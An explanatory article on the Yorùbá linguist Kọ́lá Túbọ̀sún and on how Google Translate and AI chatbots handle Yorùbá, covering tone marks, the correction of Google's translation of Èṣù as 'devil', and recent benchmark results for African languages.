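# Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún on how machine translation and AI chatbots handle Yorùbá and other African languages

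## Who is Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún, and what does a reader need to know about Yorùbá and translation software?

Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún is a Nigerian linguist, poet and translator who works on African languages in computing. His own language is Yorùbá, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in south-western Nigeria and neighbouring Benin. For more than a decade he has built tools for typing and pronouncing Yorùbá and for looking up Yorùbá names. He has also criticised technology companies for products that ignore African languages or get them wrong, including Microsoft Word, Twitter, Siri (Apple's voice assistant) and Google Translate. He got Google to stop equating Èṣù, a Yorùbá deity, with the devil in Google Translate. His more recent talks also cover artificial intelligence (AI).

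### His career

Túbọ̀sún grew up in Ìbàdàn, a large city in south-western Nigeria. In *A Digital Prophet Revisited*, a June 2026 essay on his blog KTravula, he recalls working before university in a "business centre", where he typed and sent emails that customers had written out by hand. He then studied linguistics at the University of Ìbàdàn from 2000 to 2005. During those years, Microsoft Word kept underlining his name in red as a mistake because it did not recognise Yorùbá names, a story he has told ever since.

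In response, he made a multimedia dictionary of Yorùbá names as his final-year project. Here too the computer was a problem, because he could not properly type the tone marks that the names needed. KTravula has the texts of several of his talks, from a lecture in Seoul in January 2018 to *Crossing Borders* (2025). In one, given at the University of Sussex in October 2019, he remembers handing in Yorùbá translations of engineering terms without any tone marks. He thinks his professor probably neither noticed nor cared, since they all used the same computers.

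In 2009 he went to Southern Illinois University Edwardsville as a Fulbright scholar and taught Yorùbá there. His 2012 master's thesis, listed in *Essays & Arguments* on his website, was about how American English speakers begin to learn Yorùbá tones. Back in Nigeria he taught at a Lagos high school, and in 2015 he turned the old student project into YorubaName.com, an online dictionary of names with recorded pronunciations. According to his own account of his projects, it began with a crowdfunding campaign. The public can add entries, and where people use two spellings of a name, the dictionary gives both.

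The same group released free Mac and Windows software for typing Yorùbá and Igbo, another large Nigerian language, with all their marks. Túbọ̀sún told Rising Voices (2019), which was profiling African language activists, that he began using the marks on his own name permanently only after that release.

Google employed Túbọ̀sún twice. He gave the dates in a July 2020 interview with Ukamaka Olisakwe, the editor of Isele Magazine. From October 2015 to July 2016 he was a full-time contractor, hired to lead the team creating a Nigerian English voice, which reached users of Google's maps and voice assistant in 2019. In his last weeks, when the voice project had almost stopped, he took on a side job finding the special characters of Nigerian languages for a new typing app. He asked friends on Facebook for help and did not know what the app was for until Google launched its Gboard phone keyboard.

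In his second spell, from February to December 2019, he was a linguist for African languages in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Google had released none of that work by the time he spoke to Olisakwe. When he first had the Èṣù entry changed, in 2016, his job did not involve translation, so he persuaded engineers on another team to change it.

### How Yorùbá is written

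Yorùbá uses the Latin alphabet with diacritics, which are marks added to letters. A dot below a letter changes its sound, so ẹ is roughly the vowel of English "bet", ọ is close to the vowel of "law", and ṣ is "sh". Yorùbá is also a tonal language, which means that the pitch of a syllable is as much a part of the word as its consonants are. Accents above letters show this pitch. An acute accent marks high pitch, a grave accent marks low pitch, and a vowel with no accent has the middle pitch.

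| Spelling | Pitch of the two syllables | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ọkọ | middle, middle | husband |
| ọkọ́ | middle, high | hoe |
| ọkọ̀ | middle, low | vehicle |

These words differ only in the pitch of the last syllable. Without the accents, all three become ọkọ. When people also leave out the dots, as they do on an ordinary keyboard, the words become oko, which is the correct spelling of the word for "farm".

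Without diacritics, even a short Yorùbá sentence can be read in many ways. *Ó ra ọkọ̀* means "she or he bought a vehicle". Unmarked, it becomes *O ra oko*, and the thing bought could be a vehicle, a hoe, a farm or, less plausibly, a husband. The first word could also be *o* on the middle pitch, which means "you", so the sentence has at least eight readings. A Yorùbá speaker who knows the people involved will usually pick the right one easily. A computer program has only the neighbouring words to go on, and a short sentence has very few. Túbọ̀sún has contributed to research on diacritic restoration, in which software guesses the right reading and puts the missing marks back.

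When the organisers announced the British Library's 2020 online symposium, *How Should We Write Yorùbá?*, they called diacritics essential to the language and blamed their omission on a general lack of tools for typing them and on the irregular habits of Nigerians who write in English. Túbọ̀sún similarly told Rising Voices that for years there were no free tools, and that younger people who had grown up with a weak knowledge of the language saw no reason to bother with the marks.

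Even with the right keys, Yorùbá text can cause problems for software. Computers store each character as a number under an international standard, Unicode. The standard has a single number for ọ but none for ọ̀, so software has to build that letter from ọ plus a grave accent, ò plus a dot below, or a plain o plus both. These versions look identical on a screen, but a search program that compares only the stored numbers will miss a word typed a different way unless it first converts all text to one form. In *Yoruba and Unicode*, Túbọ̀sún gives examples of books and web pages where technical problems with Yorùbá characters led to misunderstandings.

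He is not a purist about spelling, though. In September 2025, a group of self-appointed guardians of Yorùbá petitioned the Lagos state government to stop an art exhibition, partly because the artist had spelt *Ówàḿbẹ̀*, a word for lavish parties, with an m instead of an n. Túbọ̀sún pointed out that speakers cannot hear the difference. He cares about tone marks because they distinguish words, which was not at issue in the choice between m and n.

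### How translation programs and language models learn

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by a computer program, such as Google Translate. Modern systems learn from examples rather than from grammar rules entered by hand. To build one for Yorùbá, engineers collect as many sentences as they can find that people have already translated between Yorùbá and English. These sentence pairs are called training data.

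The program learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, which together determine the English it produces from Yorùbá. At the start, these numbers are more or less random. The program translates piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure compares these probabilities with what the human translator wrote and shifts all the numbers slightly to make the human's version more probable. After a great many rounds, the program can translate sentences that were not in the training data.

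The program therefore reproduces the translators' habits. If a Yorùbá word is nearly always paired with the same English word in the collected translations, users will get that English word, whether or not a Yorùbá scholar would accept it.

A large language model, the core of an AI chatbot, learns in much the same way but does not need pairs. It trains on huge amounts of ordinary text by predicting what comes next. After *Ó wa ọkọ̀ lọ sí* ("she drove to"), a model that has trained on enough Yorùbá will give a high probability to the name of a town and a low one to the word for "yesterday". Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on examples of useful answers. Such a model can also translate, because its training text comes from many languages and includes some translations.

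Writing on the anthropology blog CASTAC, a computational linguist and a linguistic anthropologist describe a large language model as a system that has "learned patterns from large amounts of words". They add that this process separates language from the setting in which people produced it. Yorùbá poses a more mundane problem when it is written without diacritics, because four different words become the same string, *oko*. The patterns the model learns for that string then mix contexts related to farming, marriage and traffic.

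Both kinds of system need a lot of text. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or recorded speech to train on, however many people speak it. Túbọ̀sún put the number of Yorùbá speakers at over 40 million in his Sussex talk and at over 30 million when he spoke to Olisakwe the following year, though he also told Rising Voices that nobody knows how many people speak any Nigerian language. A program can train only on what speakers have written down or recorded, and someone must first have gathered that material into a corpus, an organised collection of texts or recordings.

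Nigerians do most of their official writing in English, the language of government and nearly all schooling. Somebody in Ìbàdàn may speak Yorùbá all day but write every email in English, and none of that speech will reach a corpus. Túbọ̀sún told Rising Voices that publishing in Yorùbá also broke down during the economic slump from the early 1980s to the late 1990s, just before the internet arrived and began to store what people wrote.

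Researchers now use the term to mean more than a shortage of text. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), a survey of African language technology, follows Nigatu and colleagues (2024) in also counting other missing resources and socio-political factors. In *AI and Language Data Flaring in Africa* (2025), Ife Adebara compares the neglect of African language data to the flaring of gas, which oil producers burn off at the well. On this view, the material exists, or could exist, but institutions fail to collect, store or use it.

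### What he has said, and when

Túbọ̀sún has made his criticism in talks, essays and interviews over a decade. Much of it is still available in full, largely because he posts his talks on his blog. In 2022 he also published an essay on African languages and technology in The Linguist, a magazine for language professionals.

Two of the events most relevant to AI are known mainly from announcements. One was a reading from his poems at St Anne's College, Oxford, which the University of Oxford (2024) calendar dates to 5 November. The organisers' notice, Oxford Comparative Criticism and Translation's *Èṣù at the Library*, lists AI translation tools among the subjects for discussion. The other was a talk in New York on 12 March 2025. Its abstract, Columbia University's *AI & African Languages* (2025), is available, along with a passage that Túbọ̀sún quoted a few weeks later in Boston. The abstract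 opens with sentences he had given Olisakwe almost word for word in 2020, about the red line under his name and an internet that serves as "an extension of the English language empire". This is good evidence that his complaint had not changed in five years, but it is not evidence of his views on chatbots.

| Date | Occasion | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Post on the YorubaName blog | Why Èṣù is not the devil, and how he had Google Translate corrected | Full text |
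| January 2018 | Talk in Seoul | Being shut out of technology by one's language, as a kind of poverty | Full text |
| October 2019 | Talk at Sussex | Software that assumes English, and why Africans should invent tools as well as use them | Full text |
| July 2020 | Interview with Olisakwe | His work at Google, Nigerian English, and the lack of speech products | Full text |
| April/May 2022 | Essay in The Linguist | Why writing online matters, and the missing voice tools for Yorùbá, Hausa and Igbo | Magazine essay |
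| November 2024 | Reading at Oxford | Mistranslation, and Yorùbá in AI translation tools | Event listing |
| March 2025 | Talk at Columbia | His language work, and what remains to be done in AI and elsewhere | Abstract and one quoted passage |
| April 2025 | Talk at Boston University | Translation and displacement, with a passage on AI and Yorùbá | Full text |
| September 2025 | Essay on spelling | The quarrel over *Ówàḿbẹ̀*, with a forecast that speech technology will make spelling matter less | Full text |
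| June 2026 | *A Digital Prophet Revisited* | Thirty years of digital change; African language tools are better than they were, and too slow in coming | Full text |

His website lists one more essay from 2026 under *Essays & Criticism*, "Of Language Work and Interventions", for the African Studies Library. In a January 2022 Voice of America report by Timothy Obiezu, he said that a language missing from technology might almost as well not exist, since people who meet only English or Mandarin online gradually lose interest in their own language.

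Most of this record is about translation, voice and typing, and chatbots come up least. When Túbọ̀sún discussed AI in Boston, his example was the podcaster Lex Fridman's interview with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They spoke English, Russian and Ukrainian, but software had translated and re-voiced them so smoothly that Túbọ̀sún watched the whole interview in English without noticing the switches. He could not have watched it in Yorùbá, and he said that fixing this would take "a lot of clean Yorùbá data" and the resources to train models on it. Chatbots need Yorùbá text just as badly, but his example was about dubbing, and he did not describe trying a chatbot.

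## Why did Google Translate call Èṣù the devil, and what did correcting it show?

In 2015, Google Translate translated Èṣù as "devil", "demon" or "Satan". That translation was already more than 170 years old. A missionary had put it in a word list, Yorùbá Christians had made it part of everyday speech, and Google's program had picked it up. Túbọ̀sún got it changed in January 2016. The old translations came back after he left Google, and the correction returned in 2019, when he was working there again.

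### Who Èṣù is

Yorùbá religion has a supreme being, Olódùmarè, and hundreds of lesser deities, the òrìṣà. Èṣù is their messenger. He presides over crossroads and markets, and according to OkayAfrica's *Esu is Not the Devil*, devotees of all the other òrìṣà must pay him homage. The philosopher Sophie Olúwọlé compared him to a policeman, who enforces rules but does not make them. The AUC Woodruff Library's *African Traditional Religions Textbook* describes his function as translating the language of nature into human language and back.

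Èṣù can cause harm. Túbọ̀sún retells a story about him in *“Èṣù” isn’t “the Devil”; But You Knew That Already*, the December 2016 YorubaName blog post that is the main source for the Google episode. Two friends' affection for each other irritated Èṣù, so he put on an outfit that was red on one side and black on the other and walked between them. Each friend saw one colour, and their argument about which it was ended the friendship. Túbọ̀sún suggests this is why a Yorùbá saying asks Èṣù to leave the speaker alone and try somebody else's child.

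People also named their children after him. TIPs' *devil*, an entry in a reference work for Bible translators, quotes John Hargreaves, who wrote in 1965 that Yorùbá people thought Èṣù brought evil but also gave protection. The names Hargreaves gives as examples include Èṣùtoyin, "Èṣù is worthy of praise".

The comparison fails because Satan is God's enemy. Túbọ̀sún interviewed Omítọ̀nàdé Ifáwẹ̀mímọ́, a priestess of the deity Yemọja, for the African literature website Brittle Paper in 2016. She told him that Èṣù has never opposed the will of Olódùmarè, who gave him all his powers, and that Èṣù carries people's wishes up to Olódùmarè.

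### From Crowther to Google

Samuel Àjàyí Crowther was a Yorùbá man whom slavers kidnapped as a boy in 1821. A British patrol freed him from the slave ship, and he went to school in Sierra Leone and later became the first African bishop of the Anglican church. In 1843 the Church Missionary Society published his English-Yorùbá and Yorùbá-English dictionary, *Vocabulary of the Yoruba language*, which translated "Satan" and "devil" as Èṣù.

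Writers have disagreed about Crowther's motives. The playwright Wọlé Ṣóyínká accused him in 1976 of grovelling before his white superiors. The journalist Remi Oyeyemi argued that he slandered the god to take revenge on his own people for their part in the slave trade. Túbọ̀sún, who is milder, finds the choice odd for someone who knew the religion so well, but grants that it made some sense because the Yorùbá had no devil, converts needed one, and an unpredictable god was the perfect "fall guy". Crowther could have borrowed the foreign name instead. TheCable's *Is Esu really Satan* points out that John became Johanu in Yorùbá, and Jesus became Jesu.

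The Yorùbá Bible, which Crowther worked on later, does use loanwords in places. According to Alamoja Yoruba's *Èṣù Is Not Satan*, a piece written to defend the deity, it translates "Satan" as Sàtánì but always translates "devil" as Èṣù. In the Lord's Prayer, "deliver us from evil" uses a third word, *bìlísì*, from Iblis, the Arabic name for the devil. Newer versions have kept Èṣù, which *Understanding the Bible in the Nigerian Context* describes as the one constant across several Yorùbá translations.

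Most people who object to equating Èṣù with the devil blame the Bible, as Túbọ̀sún did in 2016. He changed his mind as a research fellow at the British Library, where he handled a copy of the 1843 dictionary. In May 2020 he reported on the library's *Asian and African studies blog* that Crowther wrote the entry years before he worked on the Bible.

Other dictionaries copied it. According to a catalogue note to the Church Missionary Society's *A Dictionary of the Yoruba Language*, Crowther's book, enlarged in 1852, was the standard work for many years. The Society's 1913 dictionary kept the entry. The 1962 printing defines Èṣù as "devil, Satan, demon, fiend" and òrìṣà as "an object of worship, idol", as quoted in *A Dictionary of the Yoruba Language*, a 2012 blog post comparing Yorùbá dictionaries. Túbọ̀sún found the same association in a 2003 dictionary.

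How it got from there into Google Translate is less certain. When Túbọ̀sún first heard about the problem, he said it was "probably" the fault of the Bible's translators, because Google's engineers had likely taken their data from the Bible. He made this guess before he worked at Google, and he does not cite anyone at the company for it. The guess is reasonable, because the Bible is a long text that exists in both English and Yorùbá, and its numbered verses make it easy to pair the sentences.

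But the results look slightly more like they came from a dictionary. If the Yorùbá Bible has Sàtánì for "Satan" and Èṣù for "devil", a program trained on it alone should mostly have kept the two apart. Google offered "devil", "demon" and "Satan" for Èṣù, the same three words that Túbọ̀sún (2024) quotes from Crowther's dictionary in *Èṣù at the Library & other Poems*. In his 2020 essay he traced Google's error through the dictionaries and did not repeat the guess about Bible data. Ordinary Yorùbá writing could also have produced the error, since Christians use Èṣù for all three words. The evidence does not settle which of these sources the program learned from.

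### The correction and its reversal

In October 2015 the Kenyan writer Binyavanga Wainaina tagged Túbọ̀sún on Facebook because somebody wanted to know why Google Translate gave Èṣù for "devil" and "Satan" when Èṣù was not the same thing. Túbọ̀sún replied with his guess about the Bible, started work at Google soon afterwards and forgot about the question.

In January 2016, something he does not identify reminded him of the translation. He did not know whether Google's translation engineers would listen to him. He asked people on his Facebook page what they thought of each possible replacement. A week later the translations began to change, and on 16 January he announced that Èṣù had been "relieved of its perceived demonic duties".

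| Word typed | New translation | Source of the new word |
|---|---|---|
| Èṣù | Èṣù | The name, left as it is |
| devil | Bìlísì | Arabic, and already in the Yorùbá Lord's Prayer |
| Satan | Sàtánì | The borrowed name, already in the Yorùbá Bible |
| demon | ànjọ̀nú | Also from Arabic |

Yorùbá speakers already knew all of these words. The new translations also had tone marks, which he called "the cherry on top" because most of the Yorùbá in Google Translate had none.

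About a year after Túbọ̀sún left Google, people began telling him that Google Translate was translating Èṣù as the devil again. "Being out of the system, I couldn't do anything about it," he wrote in a paragraph he later added to the blog post. He was back at Google in May 2019, when he announced on Twitter that the corrected translations had returned. He does not say who restored them.

On his website and in the British Library essay, Túbọ̀sún calls his 2015–16 work "the first permanent fix", but by his own account in the blog post, the fix lasted little more than a year. "Permanent" better describes the 2019 correction, though at the time he wrote only that he hoped it was "for good this time". The footnote in his 2024 poetry collection still describes Google's translation as changed.

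In the newspaper article *New advocates for the ancient gods of Nigeria*, Lawal (2018) says Túbọ̀sún seized the chance to work at Google because of a backlash over Èṣù. Túbọ̀sún says he joined for the voice project and had forgotten about the Èṣù question. The article also treats the correction as settled, but it was published in June 2018, when the old translations were probably back.

### Engineers and linguists

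The episode led Túbọ̀sún to complain more broadly that Google Translate was staffed by engineers rather than the language experts outsiders might imagine. He wanted tone marks on all the Yorùbá in the system, but thought this would require replacing the engineers with "actual linguists," which he called a long shot.

The Èṣù case only partly supports Túbọ̀sún. A linguist who looked the word up would have found "devil" in nearly every dictionary, and a gifted Yorùbá linguist had put it there. The engineers changed the translation quickly once a colleague made the case. Google Translate seems to have had nobody who knew the translation was disputed and whose job was to deal with it. Túbọ̀sún did this as a favour while working on another team, and nobody took over when he left.

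He does not explain why the old translations came back. Google may have retrained the program. The dictionaries, Bibles and web pages that paired Èṣù with the devil still existed, so the program would have learned the same translations again unless somebody had protected the correction. An automatic test that flagged any change to the four translations could have caught the problem immediately. The users who noticed it told him, but he was by then a former contractor, and the mistake stayed until he was an employee again.

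### The campaigners

Others besides Túbọ̀sún were trying to separate Èṣù from Satan. Global Voices' *The Yoruba campaign to correct a 140-year-old localization error* describes a campaign that followers of Yorùbá religion began in 2014 with the hashtag #EsuIsNotSatan. They march every 24 December in Lagos, Òṣogbo and other cities, and supporters have joined in from Mexico, Spain and the United States. Akanbi Ifadola Afofun, an Ifá priest in Lagos, told Global Voices in December 2024 that Solagbade Popoola had started the campaign. When asked what it had achieved, Afofun first cited Google's new translation.

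Afofun did not mention Túbọ̀sún in that interview, and Túbọ̀sún does not mention the campaign in his blog post, but the two accounts are compatible. Ifáwẹ̀mímọ́ spoke of a walk for Èṣù in December 2015, only weeks before the first correction, and Lawal reports that Google faced complaints from Yorùbá people. The campaigners had complained publicly about the translation, and they may have had something to do with the unnamed reminder in January. But the only first-hand account from inside Google is Túbọ̀sún's, and according to it, the engineers acted because he persuaded them. Wainaina, whoever asked the original question, and the people who discussed the replacements on Facebook also deserve some credit.

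### Should a translator follow usage?

The best argument against the correction is that Nigerians now use Èṣù to mean the devil, which Túbọ̀sún accepts. In his 2020 essay he wrote that they use the name interchangeably with "devil" or "Satan", that *ọmọ Èṣù* means only "child of the devil", and that most speakers do not know it was ever otherwise. Someone who pastes a Yorùbá sermon into Google Translate wants to know what the preacher meant, and since the preacher meant the devil, "Esu" is a worse translation for that reader. Keeping the name may not even help the deity. In the Yorùbá text of Revelation 20:10, Èṣù goes into the lake of fire, and a program that left the name alone would say the same of Esu in English.

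Some Christians think the usage is also right as theology. Ayo Turton, who defended Crowther in Sahara Reporters (2012), argued that Èṣù is the devil and that the missionaries only made the connection. Turton said both were cast out of heaven, but OkayAfrica's writer replies that Yorùbá cosmology has no such fall. Danoye Oguntola-Laguda, of Lagos State University, says most scholars of Yorùbá religion also equate Èṣù with the devil, but he disagrees and attributes their view partly to bias and the politics of winning converts.

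Not all Christians side with Turton. A columnist in THISDAY (2022), a Nigerian newspaper, considers the òrìṣà fallen angels but still says Crowther was wrong, because Èṣù is not Satan himself.

Túbọ̀sún's main reason for the change was that Google Translate was taking the place of books. He wrote that he found it disturbing that children and non-speakers might have nothing else to learn from. He also cared about how equating Èṣù with the devil had affected people. Families with names like Èṣùbíyìí ("Èṣù gave birth to this") had dropped them, often for a version beginning with Olú, after pressure from churches and teasing at school. In the Nigerian Tribune's *How Ajayi Crowther committed error while translating English bible to Yoruba*, Fayemi Fakayode, a leader of traditional worshippers in Ọ̀yọ́ State, blames the stereotype for discrimination and even killing.

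Usage also varies more than the objection implies, because people who worship Èṣù use the word without meaning the devil. Túbọ̀sún notes that descendants of enslaved Yorùbá people in Cuba and Brazil still revere Èṣù. Unlike a program that returns a single word, Wiktionary's entry for *Eṣu* can show readers both how people use the word and that the use is contested. It lists both meanings and labels "Satan, the Devil" as proscribed.

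For somebody looking up one word, then, Túbọ̀sún's answer is better. It is accurate about the deity and isn't biased against the people who worship him. It also causes almost no difficulty when translating from English to Yorùbá, since Christians understand *bìlísì* and *Sàtánì*. Translating sentences is harder, because a good translator would write "the devil" in a sermon and "Èṣù" in a poem about a shrine, and no fixed rule for the word can get both right.

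He never expected Google to change how Nigerians speak. The 2016 post says that the correction probably would not undo what had taken generations to ingrain. A footnote in *Èṣù at the Library*, which grew out of his encounter with Crowther's dictionary in London, says that the translation has changed but public attitudes mostly have not. Afofun was a little more hopeful that December, saying that some preachers had stopped using Èṣù's name for Satan.

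## Why does he think machines handle African languages badly, and does the evidence agree?

Túbọ̀sún's explanation is mostly historical. In his April 2025 Boston talk, which he posted on KTravula, he said the languages that work best in AI tend to be those that were already strong on the early internet and, before that, in print. A language with many books gets many web pages, and developers train their systems on both. A story in a small African language may never find a publisher, and if it does, few people outside the area will read it, so developers later find little text to train on.

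He has also given other causes. Speaking to Olisakwe, he blamed Google Translate's problems with Nigerian languages on an internet built around English, the same bias he had met when Word underlined his name. In Boston he asked for "clean" Yorùbá data. He did not define "clean", but he helped create tone-marking software, so the word presumably covers correct diacritics. In Seoul in 2018 he told his hosts that the big technology companies supported Korean because they cared about the language and about Koreans' "buying power", and that Nigerian languages got no such treatment.

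The historical part has good support. *In Africa, rescuing the languages that Western tech ignores* (O'brien and Asadu, 2021) quotes Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, who says that colonial governments feared books about revolution and restricted general writing in African languages, but allowed religious texts. This left a written record weighted toward religion. In *Human Evaluation of Yorùbá-English Google Translation*, Clement Odoje (2016) counts 17 uses of the Yorùbá verb *pa*, which can mean to kill a snake, tell a lie, clear the bush or crack a palm nut, depending on the words around it. Only seven of these uses appear in the Yorùbá Bible, so a program trained only on that text would have no examples of the other ten.

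Túbọ̀sún acknowledges that colonialism is only part of the explanation. He pointed out to Olisakwe that most Yorùbá novels came out while the British were still in Nigeria. Publishing in Yorùbá faded after they left, and he blames that on Nigerians' own "deficit of imagination".

Google has confirmed that the amount of text matters. In 2020 a spokesperson quoted in Rising Voices' *Lost in translation* said that Google Translate learned from translations already on the web, and that it had struggled to support languages with little web content.

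### Siri and the Scandinavians

Túbọ̀sún often compares Yorùbá with the Scandinavian languages to show that the number of speakers does not decide which languages companies support. Siri had voices in Swedish, Norwegian and Danish but none in Yorùbá. His speaker figures vary. At Sussex in October 2019 he gave the three languages 10.5, 4.32 and 5.5 million speakers, a total of 20.3 million, against over 40 million for Yorùbá. Nine months later he told Olisakwe that the three together had about 15 million, against over 30 million for Yorùbá. In *Your smartphone doesn’t have a Nigerian language?*, a Pulse Nigeria interview from around the launch of Google's Pixel Buds earphones, he gave Swedish only 7 million.

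His arithmetic is loose, but the argument still holds because even his highest Scandinavian total is well below his lowest figure for Yorùbá. The comparison shows only that Apple did not choose languages by counting speakers, not how it did choose them.

Túbọ̀sún put that question to Túndé Adégbọlá, the engineer who founded the African Language Technology Initiative, in an interview published as *Túndé Adégbọlá's work bridges “the language gap of the digital divide”*. Adégbọlá answered that every language has a "person-dollar value", the number of its speakers multiplied by the money in their pockets. To use invented figures, if a Swede had twenty times as much to spend as a Yorùbá speaker, ten million Swedes would be worth five times as much to a company as 40 million Yorùbá speakers.

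Adégbọlá then added a condition that matters more for Yorùbá. If people are content to do business in a foreign language, the value of their own language falls towards zero, however numerous or rich they are, and their business adds to the value of the foreign language instead. He thought this had happened to Yorùbá, Igbo and many other Nigerian languages, though not to Hausa. The condition has to be about what people will accept rather than what they can understand, because Apple made a Swedish version of Siri even though many Swedes speak excellent English.

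Túbọ̀sún partly agrees. He told Pulse Nigeria that he blamed the companies for starting with the big languages they knew, and Nigerians for having "telegraphed to the world" that English was good enough. He saw this attitude when Google released the Nigerian English voice he had worked on, and some Nigerians complained on Twitter about having to listen to a "local" voice. But taxi drivers, who used it every day, were grateful for a computer that could pronounce Lagos street names.

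Researchers have been as selective as companies about which languages they work on. O'brien and Asadu report a comparison that found hundreds of scientific reports on language technology for Dutch and about 20 for Swahili, though both languages have tens of millions of speakers.

### What he has said about AI

He made his most specific claim about AI in the Boston talk, where he said that dubbing like that of the Zelensky interview was not yet possible in Yorùbá "or any African language I know". In his September 2025 essay on *Ówàḿbẹ̀*, he predicted that AI and speech technology would make spelling less and less relevant "as we gradually revert to sound". That may be true for users, who can talk to a phone without spelling anything. But the engineers who build the system will usually still need recordings with accurate transcripts, so the tone marks he has campaigned for will still be useful.

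The only source for his November 2024 reading at Oxford is an announcement by Oxford Comparative Criticism and Translation (OCCT), a research centre there, and it does not give his opinions. OCCT's *AI, Decoloniality and Creative Poetry Translation* lists him as a participant in a 2024–25 experiment led by Matthew Reynolds, a professor of English at the university. The idea was that chatbots might suit poetry better than Google Translate does, because a user can ask a chatbot for a dialect, a historical style, a rhyme scheme or a mixture of languages. Participants were to try this in many languages, share the results online and keep diaries of their findings and feelings. Where a chatbot failed, as the organisers thought it might in low-resource languages, the participants were to work out what it would need in order to improve.

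The published results are encouraging but do not cover Yorùbá. In the case study *AI, Decoloniality and Creative Poetry Translation*, Reynolds reports that the group got varied and inventive translations out of ChatGPT by writing long, structured prompts and giving it reference texts. He has since developed an app for this kind of translation. His list of working languages includes Swahili, Hindi and Arabic but not Yorùbá, and he does not name Túbọ̀sún as a member of the research group. The group did not measure accuracy. The use of reference texts does fit Túbọ̀sún's view that models need more material, and it suggests that a user can supply some of it without retraining the model.

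### Google Translate in 2016

Odoje, a linguist at the University of Ibadan, tested Google Translate around the time Túbọ̀sún was getting the Èṣù entry changed. He had the program and human translators translate two standard sets of sentences, one in Yorùbá and one in English. Eleven students in his department then rated the translations from 1 to 5 for accuracy and fluency. A 1 for accuracy meant that none of the meaning had survived, and a 1 for fluency meant that the translation was incomprehensible.

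Google Translate averaged 1.36 for accuracy and 1.45 for fluency, while the human translators averaged 4.13 and 4.17. Some errors came from tone. *Ẹ̀yin rí Olú* means "you (plural) saw Olú", but the program confused *ẹ̀yin* with *ẹyin*, "egg", and treated the man's name as a title, producing "Emperor eggs". It handled some harder sentences, though, such as "I did not understand how I did it".

Odoje blamed the quantity and quality of the training data, but admitted that he did not know what Google had trained on. He was also testing an older kind of system, which counted how often words and phrases occurred together. His numbers show how badly that system translated, so they are not evidence of how Google Translate performs today.

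### Chatbots in 2025 and 2026

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest recent comparison. It uses AfroBench-Lite, a subset of the AfroBench benchmark, to compare how models perform in English and in 14 African languages, including Yorùbá. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest average score across the African languages.

| Task for GPT-4.1 | English | Average of 14 African languages |
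|---|---|---|
| Working out what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Identifying the topic of a text | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| General knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Translation into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| **Average** | **81.0** | **67.0** |

The first six rows give the percentage of correct answers. The translation row gives a score out of 100 for how closely the output matches a human translation, letter by letter and word by word.

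GPT-4.1 comes close to its English results when it only has to sort a request or a text into a category, but falls well behind when it has to reason or write. In mathematics, it gets 82% of problems right in English, so it can evidently do them, and most of its 22-point drop from that score must be due to language.

Yorùbá seems to be one of the weaker languages for translation, which these averages don't show. Azime and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0, a Google model, did about as badly on it as on Wolof, which has much less text available. They suspect the problem is the test rather than the model, because other researchers have found faults in FLORES, the collection of translated sentences that the test is based on.

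But Yorùbá also comes last in *AfriScience-MT* (2026), which tests translation of scientific text between English and six African languages. Hausa, one of Nigeria's three major languages along with Yorùbá and Igbo, does far better.

| Direction | Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Yorùbá | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Yorùbá to English | 46.0 | 50.9 | 55.7 |
| English to Hausa | 57.5 | 61.1 | 62.0 |
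| Hausa to English | 60.2 | 63.2 | 65.6 |

The models are evidently much better at translating from Yorùbá than into it, but a score of 20 may make their Yorùbá look worse than it is. Such scores usually measure how closely the output matches a human translation, and in Yorùbá a single missing accent is enough to prevent a match. A sentence with every word right but no tone marks would score badly. A perfect sentence might too, if its accented letters were stored in a different form from those in the reference translation. Túbọ̀sún would consider only the missing marks a real fault, but the score doesn't show which problem caused the mismatch.

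Other researchers also distrust this kind of scoring. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) replaces it with SSA-COMET, an automatic measure whose scores match human judgments more closely for African languages. Repeating Odoje's experiment with a current chatbot and a panel of Yorùbá speakers would be better still.

### Does ChatGPT understand only a fifth of Hausa?

A much more alarming figure has circulated in the news. According to a passage quoted by Human Progress, ChatGPT "recognizes only 10–20% of sentences written in Hausa". Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) has "requests" instead of "sentences" and credits the journal Nature. TRT Balkan's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* and TRT Afrika's *Ogbonge hope dey for African languages on top AI mata* (2025) both credit "research". The TRT Afrika article is in Nigerian Pidgin and has "understand" instead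 of "recognizes".

The claim can be traced to Nature but not to any identifiable study, so there is no way to check which version of ChatGPT was tested, when, or what counted as recognising a sentence. Recognising might only have meant naming the language correctly.

If the figure is meant to describe understanding, it does not fit the benchmark results. GPT-4.1 correctly identified what users wanted 84.4% of the time on average across 14 languages, including Hausa. If it had scored only 20% in Hausa, it would have had to average 89% in the other 13, which is higher than its score in English.

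A similar problem occurs in other languages. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and checked whether it replied in the same one. It did so reliably in Swahili, but in Fon, Oromo, Tigrinya, Bambara and several others it often failed or replied in English.

### Has voice translation reached Yorùbá?

To dub the Zelensky interview into Yorùbá, software would have to turn the speech into text, translate it and then speak the result in an imitation of the original voice. An error at any step carries into the later ones. The models score worst at translating into Yorùbá, and missing tone marks in the translated text would also leave the speech software without a reliable guide to pronunciation.

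Some of the parts exist. The proceedings of the *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing*, held in Morocco in March 2026, include one paper evaluating speech recognition on spoken Yorùbá proverbs and another on Yorùbá speech synthesis for visually impaired students. A third paper covers real-time spoken translation, but in Ugandan languages.

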